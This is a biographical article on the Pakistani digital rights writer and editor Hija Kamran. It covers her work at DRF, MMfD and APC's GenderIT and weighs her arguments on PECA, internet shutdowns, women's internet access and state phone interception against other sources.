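# Hija Kamran: Pakistani digital rights writer, editor and advocate

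## Training, first advocacy work and career in outline

Hija Kamran is a Pakistani writer, editor and campaigner on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. Her GenderIT author page, *Hija Kamran*, lists her as the lead editor of GenderIT, which covers internet policy and culture from a feminist perspective. GenderIT is part of the Women's Rights Programme of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of organisations that works on internet access, rights and gender. Before APC she worked for two Pakistani non-profits, the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) and Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD). She writes mostly about surveillance, censorship and online violence against women, and since 2025 she has also written about artificial intelligence.

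### Digital rights and the cybercrime law

Much digital rights campaigning in Pakistan concerns the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA). The National Assembly approved it in August 2016 as part of the counter-terrorism plan that followed an attack on a school in Peshawar in December 2014. Its stated targets include cyberstalking, online harassment, cyberterrorism and blasphemy. Privacy International's *State of Privacy Pakistan* (2019), which the British group produced with DRF, describes the powers that worry campaigners. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the regulator, may block anything online that it considers contrary to "the glory of Islam", national security, public order, decency or morality. A court may order an agency to collect data from a provider's network in real time. Providers must also keep traffic data for at least a year and give it to investigators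 who have a warrant. Critics object most to the broad wording, which lets officials decide what counts as indecent or as a threat to order.

In January 2025, Parliament amended PECA to create an offence of spreading false information online, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to two million rupees. Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) reported that the amendment also widened the definition of a social media platform, and that journalists walked out of the Senate gallery as it passed. In the 2025 essay *The Digital Backlash*, Kamran objects that nobody can reliably trace where a false story began, so a person who merely shares one risks prison. The authorities have used PECA repeatedly, according to the European Union asylum agency's briefing *Authorities’ surveillance capabilities, including online*. DRF still listed the law among the threats to activists in its 2026 submission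 to the UN human rights office, *Protection of human rights defenders in the digital age*.

Only a few organisations do this work, and they know each other well. Bolo Bhi, a civil liberties group, took the government to court over website blocking, and its co-founder led the 2015 campaign to stop PECA, according to the speaker biography *Farieha Aziz*. Bytes for All petitioned the Lahore High Court in 2013 after researchers found a server for the commercial spyware FinFisher running in Pakistan. In August 2016 it wrote a joint submission to the UN Human Rights Committee, *Suggestions for internet-related human rights questions*, with APC and Media Matters for Democracy, both of which Kamran later worked for.

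Kamran's documented career begins at DRF, which the lawyer Nighat Dad founded in 2013, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Rights in Pakistan* (2022), or in 2012, according to *Protecting digital rights in Pakistan* from IDRC, the Canadian development research agency. Dad now also sits on the Oversight Board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to Internet Governance Forum's *Nighat Dad*. In The Express Tribune's *Most Pakistanis are in the dark about digital rights, says Nighat Dad* (2020), she blamed low public awareness for making it easy to violate people's rights online. This view helps explain why so much of DRF's work, and of Kamran's part in it, took the form of workshops, explainers and press statements. In December 2016 DRF also opened a toll-free Cyber Harassment Helpline, which offers legal advice, digital security support and counselling, according to ITU,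 the UN telecommunications agency.

### Training and work at the Digital Rights Foundation

Kamran has "formal training in marketing", which she combines with an understanding of rights-based advocacy, according to her APC staff page, *Hija Kamran*. Neither that page nor her biographies at GenderIT, Global Voices and The News mention a background in law or computing, or name a degree or institution.

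No source gives the dates when she joined or left Digital Rights Foundation (DRF). Her earliest dated piece for it is a blog post of 20 February 2017, "F is for Fake News!". A month later she wrote *We’re Coming to RightsCon2017 and It’s Going To Be Big!* (2017). The latest dated record of her there is a press statement of 13 July 2018, *DRF and NetBlocks strongly condemn the blocking of Slate Magazine in Pakistan* (2018). GenderIT puts her experience at more than a decade, so she probably started somewhat before 2017, at DRF or elsewhere.

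Kamran's post on fake news for the Digital Rights Foundation blog describes Pakistani cases in which invented stories did damage. In December 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to a fabricated Israeli threat by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. In January 2017 five bloggers and activists disappeared, and a television host accused them of blasphemy, which can carry the death penalty. Kamran suggested fact-checking by journalists, a few questions that readers could ask about a source, and more openness from government. She did not propose a criminal offence, so her opposition to the 2025 amendment is consistent with the post, written eight years earlier. However, she reported without objection that the broadcasting regulator had banned the host's programme after complaints.

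RightsCon, an annual conference on digital rights run by the campaign group Access Now, met in Brussels in March 2017. DRF's programme listed Kamran on a 30 March panel about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and zero rating, the practice of not counting selected services against customers' data allowances. The panel was to compare developing and developed countries, with speakers from India, Nigeria and the European consumer organisation BEUC. The next day she was due to moderate a discussion of online violence against women. Its premise was that commentators blame the whole culture for such violence much more readily when it happens in Pakistan or India than when it happens in Europe or North America.

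In August 2017, Kamran and Zoya Rehman, her colleague at Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), wrote about a case of that violence in a blog for the newspaper Dawn. Ayesha Gulalai, a member of parliament, had accused the chairman of her own party of harassment, and much of the public turned on her. DRF said the blog was about the treatment of women who break their silence. DRF also reported that Kamran and Dad ran a workshop on online safety and privacy during a trip to Karachi.

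In this period she wrote about internet shutdowns more than any other subject. In August 2017 the American online magazine Slate published *A Year Without the Internet*, her report on the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), on the Afghan border. The government had cut mobile internet there on 12 June 2016, a day after armed clashes at the Torkham border crossing. Fixed broadband made up less than 5 per cent of connections, and a researcher from the region told her that getting it required military approval. A student leader said that 40,000 of FATA's 70,000 students had no course books and could have read them online. Families had lost the internet cafes from which they called relatives working in the Gulf. Rasool Dawar, a journalist in Peshawar, said that colleagues travelled 50 to 60 kilometres a day to file their reports.

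The article is persuasive about the harm the shutdown caused, although it rests on a small number of interviews. Kamran barely discusses the security case for shutdowns. According to Freedom House, the American democracy watchdog, the government justified suspensions elsewhere in Pakistan by the risk that terrorists would use the networks to coordinate attacks. Kamran does not ask whether cutting the service prevents attacks, although one of her own examples bears on the question. Two bombs went off in Parachinar, in FATA, in June 2017, a year into the shutdown. She uses the bombing to show that neither it nor the protest that followed got much press coverage.

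On 26 February 2018 the Islamabad High Court ruled network shutdowns illegal because access to telecommunications is a fundamental right, and Kamran wrote the update for Digital Rights Foundation (DRF). In May she attended UNESCO's World Press Freedom Day events in Accra, Ghana, where she presented her interviews with journalists in FATA at a session on shutdowns. DRF's summary of her talk says the journalists travelled 20 kilometres to deliver news, well short of the distance given in Slate; she may have been drawing on different interviews. On a UNESCO panel about artistic freedom, she said that abuse of women artists tends to be personal, while men face criticism of their work. According to DRF, she also trained partner organisations of the Media Foundation for West Africa in digital rights advocacy, using South Asian cases and focusing on how to argue against shutdowns.

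In July 2018 Kamran worked on two statements in the same week, one on legislation and one on censorship. On 11 July DRF responded to the government's draft Personal Data Protection Bill with a text she drafted with Shmyla Khan. They welcomed the bill, which had taken up some of DRF's earlier recommendations. But they found its language on "consent" and "public interest" vague, saw conflicts with PECA, and warned that it gave the authorities and data controllers broad powers over people's information.

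The next day NetBlocks, a group that measures internet disruptions, detected that Slate was unreachable in Pakistan. It took 480 sets of measurements over 12 hours and found a pattern consistent with deliberate filtering on the main providers, while the site stayed reachable abroad. Slate's own visitor figures showed a drop in traffic from Pakistan. With a general election less than two weeks away, Kamran, as communications manager, called the block an attack on the constitutional rights to speech and information. She demanded that the authorities lift it and tell citizens the reason. The measurements are good evidence that somebody filtered the site on purpose, but weaker evidence of who gave the order. DRF named the PTA based on its own attempts to open the site, and the regulator had issued no notice.

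The demand for reasons later found support in the Islamabad High Court, which ruled in September 2019 on the blocking of another website, that of the Awami Workers Party. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) reports that the court barred the PTA from blocking a site without written notice and a chance for the other side to respond. The same survey reports that users found Slate inaccessible in November 2019.

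### Articles for other outlets

Kamran wrote two long opinion pieces for The News on Sunday, the weekend magazine of a Pakistani English-language daily. She wrote the first with Jannat Ali Kalyar while she was at DRF, and it appeared on 22 April 2018. In *Privacy online*, Kamran and Kalyar (2018) argue that personal data is the user's property and that Pakistanis have no legal recourse when social media companies misuse it. A few weeks earlier, it had been reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of Facebook users, including friends of the people who had answered its survey. Pakistan had no equivalent of the General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect in Europe and under which a company can be fined 4 per cent of its global turnover for a single violation.

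The article is strongest on local detail. The Punjab government had launched a safety app that tracks women's locations, with a privacy policy copied from American websites, and Kamran and Kalyar point out that an abusive family could use such tracking to control a woman's movements. Their conclusion that the government is more responsible than the companies for protecting data is harder to reconcile with their evidence, which includes repeated breaches of the state's own identity database, NADRA. A data protection law enforced by that same state would help only if it bound public bodies too. Kamran and Kalyar do ask for a review of data collection by both public and private bodies, and DRF took the worry about official powers further in its July statement on the bill.

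She had moved to MMfD by the time the later piece appeared on 9 February 2020. In *Are Facebook and Twitter failing us?*, Kamran (2020) argues that the platforms have rules that look adequate but enforce them selectively. In one of her examples, Facebook failed to remove a fake profile that a man had made from a woman's edited photographs to blackmail her. In others, Pakistani women lost their accounts for answering their harassers, and moderators took down a job advertisement because it encouraged women to apply.

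Kamran attributes all this to companies that put profit before safety, but some of her cases suggest a narrower cause. She writes that a video of a man's suicide stayed online for months because he was speaking Sindhi and moderation failed to overcome the language barrier. Both explanations could be true, since hiring moderators who know Sindhi costs money, but the article does not show that cost was the reason. Her examples also cannot show how often enforcement fails, though she can fairly reply that Amnesty International asked Twitter three times for figures on its handling of reports and Twitter refused.

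*The Digital Backlash* appeared on DRF's website in 2025, years after her last dated work there. It measures Pakistan against the Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action, the programme for gender equality that 189 states adopted at a UN conference in 1995. Pakistan's review report of September 2024 lists new laws and institutions and presents the Aurat March, an annual women's march, as a success. Kamran replies that officials repeatedly deny the march permits, that extremists have thrown stones at the marchers, and that organisers face accusations of blasphemy. She argues that online safety, access and freedom from surveillance belong at the centre of gender policy, because violence and control now move constantly between online and offline life. She had put a similar case to UN Women in an expert paper, in which she asked how governments would write the declaration today.

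The statistics in Kamran's essay are less gloomy than its argument. She cites figures from GSMA, the mobile industry's association, on the gap between women and men in Pakistan. The gap in phone ownership went from 37 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2024, which she calls a growing disparity, though one point in five years is close to no change. The gap in mobile internet use fell from 71 to 38 per cent over the same period. Kamran acknowledges that fall but argues that coming online exposes women to harm, citing 166 harassment complaints to DRF's helpline in January 2025. Those complaints show that at least five people a day, on average, were seeking help, but not whether the cause was more abuse, more users or greater awareness of the helpline.

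*The Digital Backlash* also does not specify which parts of PECA Kamran would keep. She wants the state to protect women from online abuse but to have less power over online speech, and the Act covers both. She suggests that Pakistan's laws mostly recognise women's needs, and that the problem is enforcement by officials who lack the training or sensitivity for such cases. Digital Rights Foundation took a similar position in 2018, when it called PECA draconian but saw some good in convictions under it for blackmail and child abuse images.

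### Roles and biographies

Kamran had left DRF by August 2019. *MMfD's Hija Kamran on content moderation and censorships* (2019), published on MMfD's news website, Digital Rights Monitor, introduces her as MMfD's programs manager. She was its digital project lead by May 2021, according to Asia Democracy Chronicles' *Social media ban in the name of public order and safety* (2021). Her latest dated report for the Monitor is *Mobile Internet Restored in Former FATA's Kurram Agency*, from 29 December 2021. The dates given for her two MMfD roles are the earliest on which a source shows her in each, not documented start dates.

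| Organisation | Role | Date | Status of the date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | Blog author, no title given | 20 February 2017 | First seen | Digital Rights Foundation |
| DRF | Communications manager | 13 July 2018 | First seen | Digital Rights Foundation |
| MMfD | Programs manager | 21 August 2019 | First seen | Digital Rights Monitor |
| MMfD | Digital project lead | 1 May 2021 | First seen | Asia Democracy Chronicles |
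| APC | Content coordinator and editor of GenderIT | Undated | Start not documented | APC |
| APC | Lead editor of GenderIT | 2025 or later | First seen, on a page that lists an essay about a 2025 bill | GenderIT |

Her author biographies changed with her jobs. The News describes her as a "communications-for-development (C4D) specialist and researcher" working in Pakistan. C4D is the use of communication to support social and economic change. Her profile on Global Voices, an international citizen-media site, has nearly the same wording, although no article of hers there from before 2026 has been found. Her biographies at APC don't mention C4D. An earlier GenderIT biography lists her as editor and content coordinator, and the later one lists her as lead editor, with experience of policy and advocacy across the Global South.

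## Media Matters for Democracy: the Digital Rights Monitor and a study of women's internet access

Kamran was writing for MMfD by July 2019, a month before the earliest record of her as its programs manager. MMfD, founded by a group of journalists, works on press freedom as well as digital rights. It offers training and legal aid, publishes policy research and brings public interest court cases. Its founder and executive director is Asad Baig, an Islamabad journalist who also heads an incubator for digital media start-ups.

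Digital Rights Monitor (DRM) is MMfD's website for news, comment and research on digital rights and internet governance in Pakistan. It is part of a project to improve how the country's media cover the subject. MMfD therefore both publishes news and is a party to some of the disputes its writers cover.

Kamran's responsibilities at DRM are unclear. Her author biography there says only that she writes about digital rights and internet governance "from a feminist perspective". Her later APC profile describes her as the editor of GenderIT but mentions no editorial post at DRM. Her DRM author archive has at least 18 pages, most with five posts each, so she published more than 80 pieces on the site. She wrote news reports for it until 23 February 2022, and only occasional comment pieces after that.

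Usman Shahid later managed the site. *Stories by Usman Shahid*, his author page at the newspaper Dawn, lists him as project coordinator of MMfD's digital rights programme, with DRM among his duties. His posts for DRM go back to at least December 2022. No source shows whether he took over directly from Kamran or whether she had held the same job.

### Reporting on blocked websites and suspended accounts

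One of Kamran's early court reports, *“Cannot close our eyes to such actions”, says Justice Minallah* (2019), covered an Islamabad High Court hearing on 28 August 2019 about the website of the Awami Workers Party, a left-wing party. The PTA had blocked the site weeks before the 2018 general election. The PTA's lawyers argued that the site carried hateful content. Justice Athar Minallah asked what authority the PTA had to act without giving the party notice or a chance to respond, and whether it would take down the court's own website too. He told the PTA to send an authorised officer to the next hearing, on 12 September.

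The court heard the case together with a petition from Baig challenging the shutdown of 22 news websites after a sit-in at Faizabad. Kamran was reporting on litigation by the head of her own organisation. She told readers that Baig had founded MMfD, but she also wrote, without attributing the opinion to anyone, that the PTA's lawyers had failed to produce satisfactory evidence or arguments.

The court still ruled against the regulator. Kamran's colleague Amel Ghani reported on DRM that the court had found the PTA in violation of several laws (*IHC directs PTA to provide opportunity of hearing before blocking online content*, 2019). According to Dawn's *Blocking websites unlawfully* (2019), the court held that the PTA had blocked more than 800,000 websites in breach of the statute. The regulator admitted that it had never drawn up the blocking rules PECA had required since 2016.

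That same August, the PTA itself complained of censorship by Twitter. India had just repealed Article 370 of its constitution, which gave Jammu and Kashmir a special status, and had cut off communications there. Twitter then suspended about 200 accounts, which Pakistani officials said had been tweeting about Kashmir. Twitter denied any political bias. Kamran went on PTV World, the English-language channel of Pakistan's state broadcaster, to discuss bias in content moderation and the silencing of narratives.

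She returned to the subject on 6 September, after the journalist Gharida Farooqi published an email in which Twitter told her that an authorised entity, such as a government agency, had made a legal request to remove her tweets. Farooqi said the request came from India and concerned Kashmir and Balochistan. In *Gharida Farooqi’s pro-Kashmir tweets reported by Indian authorities* (2019), Kamran treated the email as confirmation that the Indian government was trying to get such content blocked. MMfD's co-founder, Sadaf Khan, told her that India might also be behind the mass suspensions, and that Twitter had commercial reasons to comply because it did far more business in India than in Pakistan.

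The email is good evidence for the first claim. CPJ, an American press freedom group, also retrieved requests that Indian authorities had sent to Twitter (CPJ, 2019). In December 2018, David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, asked Twitter to explain why it was withholding tweets and accounts that discussed Kashmir. He told CPJ that he had received no public response.

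The evidence that India caused the suspensions is much weaker. Twitter took no action against Farooqi, because her tweets did not break its rules. Kamran also cited Twitter's own figures, which showed that it had complied with 2 per cent of India's removal requests and none of Pakistan's, but this means it refused 98 per cent of India's requests. She acknowledged that nobody could be sure why the rates differed. Apart from a general statement from Twitter, she included comments only from Khan and from her former DRF colleague Shmyla Khan. She did not mention that the government protesting about the suspensions was defending its own website blocks in court.

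In other reports Kamran followed a single dispute over several months. On 7 April 2021 she reported that the information technology ministry had invited a few stakeholders to a meeting about its social media rules, and on 29 April that it had opened registration for public sessions. That July the Islamabad High Court issued notices to the ministry and the PTA on a petition against Pakistan's fourth ban on the video app TikTok. She followed this with a feature, *The TikTok Curse: The Constant Struggle to Create* (2021), and reported the end of the ban in *PTA lifts ban on TikTok after four months* (2021). She also covered privacy violations by private organisations. One report concerned hospital staff in Sheikhupura, Punjab, who had allegedly filmed women in childbirth.

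### "Women Disconnected"

In January 2021 MMfD published *Women Disconnected: Feminist Case Studies on the Gender Digital Divide Amidst COVID-19*, a study of the obstacles women face in getting online. The gender digital divide is the gap between women and men in access to the internet and devices and in freedom to use them. Kamran was one of the researchers, along with Zoya Rehman, another former DRF colleague, who had become MMfD's special projects manager.

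The researchers surveyed 215 women from across Pakistan and carried out in-depth interviews. The main finding, which MMfD announced in Digital Rights Monitor's *6 in 10 women face restrictions when accessing the internet* (2021), was that six in ten of the internet users surveyed faced some restriction from their families. More than a third of respondents acknowledged that girls faced tighter restrictions than boys, and 16 per cent said girls were not allowed online at all.

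The Express Tribune's *6 in 10 women face restrictions when accessing internet in Pakistan* (2021) reports that 32 per cent of the women could use the internet only for certain tasks, such as classes or talking to relatives, and another 33 per cent only for a limited time. MMfD's announcement describes the task limit as applying to a majority, which is hard to reconcile with the 32 per cent figure. Of the respondents, 54 per cent said their families thought badly of women's internet use or had concerns about it, and 21 per cent said their families considered it good.

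Eight in ten respondents said they needed the internet more during lockdown, but some lost the connection they had used at work or college. At home they competed with relatives for devices and bandwidth. Women told the researchers that their families watched them more closely and that threats of domestic violence had increased. In the former tribal districts, the researchers heard of women who had died, some in childbirth, because nobody could contact emergency services.

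According to Dawn's *Internet access* (2021), MMfD recommended, among other measures, that the government set up public Wi-Fi spaces that women could use, with "cultural dynamics" in mind. Kamran said the government was responsible for ensuring that every citizen had open, affordable and safe internet access.

### How far the survey can be generalised

MMfD did not explain in its announcement how it recruited the 215 women, and this matters more than the size of the sample. If the researchers had chosen the women at random, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, precise enough to show that family restrictions are common. Without random selection, that margin does not apply. The researchers acknowledged that they had relied heavily on anecdotal evidence and reported incidents because neither the PTA nor the phone companies published data on the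 divide. Rehman also stressed that there is no single kind of Pakistani woman. The newspaper nevertheless applied the result to women in Pakistan generally in its headline.

A comparison with national data suggests that MMfD's sample was unusually well connected. For *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), part of its annual research, GSMA interviewed roughly 1,000 adults in Pakistan face to face in late 2025. *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Pakistani women used mobile internet. In MMfD's survey, five years earlier, about eight in ten women were online. Of those users, 88 per cent had their own device, while GSMA found that only 72 per cent of female users owned a phone that could connect to the internet.

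| Pakistan, 2025 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Use mobile internet | 53% | 58% |
| Own a mobile phone | 68% | 93% |
| Own a smartphone | 40% | 57% |
| Mobile internet users with no internet-enabled phone of their own | 28% | 4% |
| Aware non-users whose main barrier is reading and writing | 32% | 32% |
| Aware non-users whose main barrier is family disapproval | 17% | 2% |

These are GSMA's figures as Hussain reports them. "Aware non-users" know of mobile internet but do not use it. GSMA measures the gap as how much less likely women are than men to have access, so 53 per cent of women against 58 per cent of men is a gap of 8 per cent. The gap was 25 per cent the year before. Kamran gave 38 per cent for 2024 in *The Digital Backlash*, probably because she was using an earlier edition with older survey data. The sample had about 500 people of each sex, so a five-point difference is within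 sampling error and the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

The gap in phone ownership remains much larger, at 27 per cent, and is the widest of the 14 countries. Many women use someone else's phone, which limits how often they can go online and how much privacy they have. Among women who use mobile internet, 94 per cent of those with their own device go online every day, compared with 48 per cent of those without one. A national figure for internet use can therefore improve quickly while many women still depend on a relative's permission. This makes MMfD's questions about restrictions useful, even though its sample cannot show how many women in the country face them.

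### Lack of access as a form of violence

Kamran had made a stronger claim about the divide in 2020, when she and Baig proposed a workshop for that year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. The proposal, *Digital divide as gender based violence during COVID-19* (2020), lists Valeria Betancourt and Bishakha Datta from civil society groups and Xianhong Hu from an intergovernmental organisation as speakers. Kamran was to be moderator and rapporteur of the hour-long round table, which was meant to work towards policy recommendations.

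It is doubtful that the workshop took place. The forum's page for it has no date, room or report, whereas IGF's *Building digital bridges* (2020), the page for another session on women's access that year, gives a time on 9 November and a room number.

In their proposal, Kamran and Baig treat families' bans on women owning a phone or using the internet freely as violence in itself. Lockdown made the consequences worse. A woman who had found support groups online could no longer reach them, while her abuser was at home all day. She could also lose her online income, and missing online advice about the virus could endanger her life. Kamran and Baig wanted the divide recognised as "a form of violence and a matter of life and death".

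This is persuasive where somebody deliberately keeps a woman offline, since abusers use isolation to control women. It is less convincing as a description of the whole divide, because the proposal itself names affordability as another cause. In MMfD's survey, 76 per cent of respondents called the internet expensive, and seven in ten of the women who did not use it came from families earning less than 30,000 rupees a month.

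Infrastructure mattered at least as much. Of the respondents who could not use the internet, 80 per cent lived in one district, South Waziristan. That is only about 34 women, if those who could not use the internet are the same two in ten who told the researchers they did not use it at all. (The Express Tribune reversed the two-in-ten figure, reporting that eight in ten women from the former tribal districts were offline.) A Digital Rights Monitor feature about Raziya Mehsud, a woman journalist from the town of Ladha, illustrates the district's problem. Ladha had no mobile phone towers and no internet connection, so she could not have gone online there even if her family's attitudes had changed. Since many of the non-users must have been both poor and from South Waziristan, the survey cannot separate the effect of cost from that of missing infrastructure.

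GSMA's national figures also support the economic explanation for women who are completely offline. Of the women who knew of mobile internet but did not use it, 57 per cent named reading and writing among their barriers, 47 per cent the price of a handset and 44 per cent the price of data. Family disapproval was the main barrier for 17 per cent of them, or about one in twenty of all Pakistani women.

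Yet women differ most from men on family disapproval, for which the figure among men was 2 per cent. Literacy was the main barrier for equal shares of both. Even cost and infrastructure can affect men and women differently. A household with one phone has to decide who keeps it, and during the pandemic men in the former tribal districts could use internet centres that the army had set up. Family control also affects many women who count as users, because they share a phone or have permission only for certain tasks.

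Kamran's explanation of the study was broader than the workshop's title. She called the divide "life-threatening" and attributed it to missing infrastructure, cost and patriarchal restrictions, which need different remedies. A new cell tower does not help a woman whose family forbids her to have a phone, and public Wi-Fi helps only women who can leave the house to use it. Treating every case as violence would make it harder to tell which remedy a woman needs.

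## The Association for Progressive Communications: editing GenderIT and writing on surveillance law

By October 2022 Kamran was working for APC. The network began in 1990, and her previous employer, MMfD, is a member. APC's Women's Rights Programme helps women's movements use the internet for their own work and influence the rules that govern it. APC lists the Internet Governance Forum, the UN Human Rights Council and the UN Commission on the Status of Women among the places where the programme does this. The programme's guiding text is the Feminist Principles of the Internet, a set of statements about what women and sexual minorities need in order to use the internet freely.

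### Editing GenderIT

According to APC's job description, the GenderIT editor draws up an editorial plan, manages deadlines with outside contributors, and is responsible for the quality and diversity of what the site publishes. She also belongs to the Women's Rights Programme's research team, where she advises research partners on concepts and methods and helps produce the programme's main publications.

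Kamran signed a 2024 paper as a digital rights advocate at APC. In March 2025 APC still listed her as content coordinator and editor, her earlier title. By 2026 she was lead editor and an advocacy strategist. It is unclear whether becoming lead editor changed her duties or only her title.

GenderIT groups much of its writing into themed editions. One from her time as editor, *Looking forward: Feminist Futures Beyond Beijing+30*, marks the thirtieth anniversary of the Beijing Declaration and is about what feminists should work for next. Another, *Research as movement building*, covers research on technology-facilitated gender-based violence, meaning abuse that targets people because of their gender and is carried out or made worse through digital tools. Its contributors come from the Feminist Internet Research Network and its partners. According to GenderIT, they reflect on what it means to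 do such research during wars and a growing backlash against women's rights. Her GenderIT author page also lists her essay on whether feminist AI is possible.

### Two papers for UN Women

The earliest dated evidence of Kamran's work at APC is an October 2022 expert paper for UN Women, written with her colleagues Jan Moolman and Erika Smith. Drawing on the experience of women journalists, they treat online abuse as a free expression issue and warn that laws against it can backfire. If abuse drives a reporter offline, she loses her freedom of speech as well as her safety, though governments often present the two as competing goals. A vague law against abuse may then give officials another way to silence her.

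Kamran returned to the subject alone two years later. In August 2024, UN Women held an online expert meeting to prepare for the anniversary of the Beijing Declaration. In *Charting the Future*, Kamran (2024) proposed that governments bring digital technology into all 12 of the declaration's areas of concern. She gave most attention to Section J, on women and the media, which APC had helped to draft. She cited an Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which more than 85 per cent of women had witnessed online violence and at least 35 per cent had experienced it. Her main example among journalists was Maria Ressa, the Filipino Nobel laureate, whose harassers have threatened her with rape and death.

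Her own evidence suggests that a longer declaration might achieve little, because governments have largely ignored the existing Section J. In its 2019 report to UN Women, Pakistan said that the government had ensured fair representation of women in the media, but it did not mention online violence. Kamran is encouraged that governments still file these reports, because campaigners can use them to hold governments to account.

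She also recommended that states update their laws on online harassment without restricting other rights. She uses PECA as an example of a law that did restrict them. In 2024 she wrote that the government had promoted it as a way of "protecting the daughters of the nation" but first used it to arrest bloggers and journalists who had criticised state institutions. In 2021 she and Meher Ahmad reported for the technology magazine Rest of World on a woman who had not been helped by Pakistan's law on intimate images, although it was stronger than most.

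### The order on phone interception

On 8 July 2024 Pakistan's information technology ministry authorised officers of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the country's main, military-run intelligence agency, to intercept calls and messages on any telecommunication system. Kamran responded on GenderIT with *Pakistan's Digital Panopticon* (2024), whose title refers to a prison where inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. She argues that the order may be legal but violates the constitution, and that it threatens journalists, activists and dissidents most.

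The ministry relied on section 54 of the Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-organization) Act 1996. Regardless of other laws, this section allows the federal government to authorise "any person or persons" to intercept communications in the interest of national security or "in the apprehension of any offence". Kamran objects that no Pakistani law defines national security comprehensively, and that the government's National Security Policy for 2022–2026 does not define it either. She says little about the second ground, which is even wider because it could cover any crime.

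She contrasts this power with the Investigation for Fair Trial Act 2013, which requires a court order and limits surveillance to 60 days. Qazi (2025), a Pakistani lawyer, adds in *The Politics of Exposure* that the Act covers only terrorist offences and that an agency needs the interior minister's permission before it can ask a judge for a warrant. No court had issued a warrant under the Act in 11 years. Kamran comments that it would be naive to conclude that the state had never tapped a phone.

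She writes, incorrectly, that interception under either Act "merits a court order"; section 54 does not require one. She also does not discuss the harder question of which Act prevails. Each has a clause giving it priority over other laws. Qazi explains that courts normally prefer the later of two conflicting statutes, which would favour the 2013 Act and its warrants, but they also consider the purpose of each. Neither Parliament nor the higher courts have settled the matter.

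Kamran's constitutional argument depends on a Supreme Court judgment about the phone tapping of judges, politicians and senior officers under Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto. She dates the judgment to 1996, but Qazi and The Diplomat's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Pakistan* both correctly give 1997; 1996 was the year the president dismissed Bhutto's government, partly because of the tapping. The judges held by six votes to one that the tapping had no basis in law. They also held that the right to privacy in Article 14 of the constitution protects people wherever they are, not only at home.

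However, the judgment also accepted that defence and national security could justify tapping, according to Qazi. The government now invokes that ground, so Kamran goes too far when she writes that the court deemed surveillance unconstitutional. Her case is stronger as an argument about safeguards, because Section 54 sets no time limit, requires no warrant and provides no penalty for misuse.

Section 54 was already 28 years old when the ministry acted in July 2024. Kamran argues that it acted then because the government wanted to escape accountability in a case before the Islamabad High Court. Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, and Najam us Saqib, the son of a former chief justice, had gone to court after recordings of their private calls appeared online. For months, government departments told the court that they had not authorised anyone to intercept calls.

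On 25 June 2024 Justice Babar Sattar held that surveillance in breach of the 2013 Act was a crime. He added that the prime minister and cabinet would be responsible for any mass surveillance that came to light. The government appealed on 5 July and issued the ISI order on 8 July. This timing supports Kamran's explanation but doesn't prove the motive. The order could not excuse earlier interception. In Qazi's view, phone companies that had let agencies use their equipment before 8 July would have broken the 2013 Act.

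### How the interception system works

The same case revealed the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), which gives state agencies access to subscribers' calls, messages and browsing data. In March 2024 the PTA had told the court that companies had to maintain the system, but claimed it was not in use. In June the companies said they had to pay for the equipment, import it and install it at a surveillance centre for agencies they did not name.

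An operator there enters a number that identifies a subscriber's SIM card or handset. The system then automatically sends the person's text messages, call records and other metadata (data about a communication, such as its time and the numbers involved) to a monitoring centre. A second server sends the content that passes through the network, including audio, video and search histories, for the centre to store. The centre also receives encrypted WhatsApp messages but cannot read them, so the agency would have to ask the app's owner to decrypt them. The companies said they had no way of knowing whom the agencies were watching.

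Each company must be able to put up to 2 per cent of its customers under surveillance at once. Kamran gives the total as up to four million people, which fits the size of the market. The four main mobile companies had about 195 million subscribers in 2025, and 2 per cent of that is 3.9 million. But this is the system's capacity, and nobody outside the agencies knows how much of it they use. The Diplomat confuses capacity with use when it reports that the authorities "are monitoring more than 4 million citizens". Some people have more than one SIM card, so four million subscriptions would mean fewer than four million people.

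Kamran explains the technology through deep packet inspection (DPI). Data travels in packets, each with a header that works like the address on an envelope. Ordinary network equipment reads the header to send the packet to the right place. DPI equipment also examines the contents, so it can identify the app or service in use and read unencrypted data. Kamran correctly notes that it cannot read encrypted chats.

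### Who supplied the equipment

Kamran inferred from this description that LIMS was an extension of the DPI-based web-monitoring system that Pakistan had obtained in 2018 from Sandvine, a Canadian company. She acknowledged that little was known about LIMS and said the available information suggested this link.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), which announced the results of a year-long investigation that September, contradicts her. It describes LIMS and the Web Monitoring System as two systems with different suppliers.

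| System | Main use | Suppliers, according to Amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| LIMS | Intercepting the calls, messages and browsing data of chosen subscribers | Utimaco (Germany), through Datafusion (United Arab Emirates) |
| Web Monitoring System, first version, 2018 | Monitoring traffic and blocking websites | Sandvine (Canada), now AppLogic Networks |
| Web Monitoring System, second version, 2023 | The same, and blocking virtual private networks (VPNs) | Geedge Networks (China), with components from Niagara Networks (United States) and Thales (France) |

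Kamran had therefore attributed one system to the other's supplier. Sandvine's technology was probably no longer in use when she wrote, since Amnesty dates its replacement to 2023. In 2015, Privacy International had already named the correct supplier, Utimaco, among the firms whose surveillance technology Pakistan had obtained.

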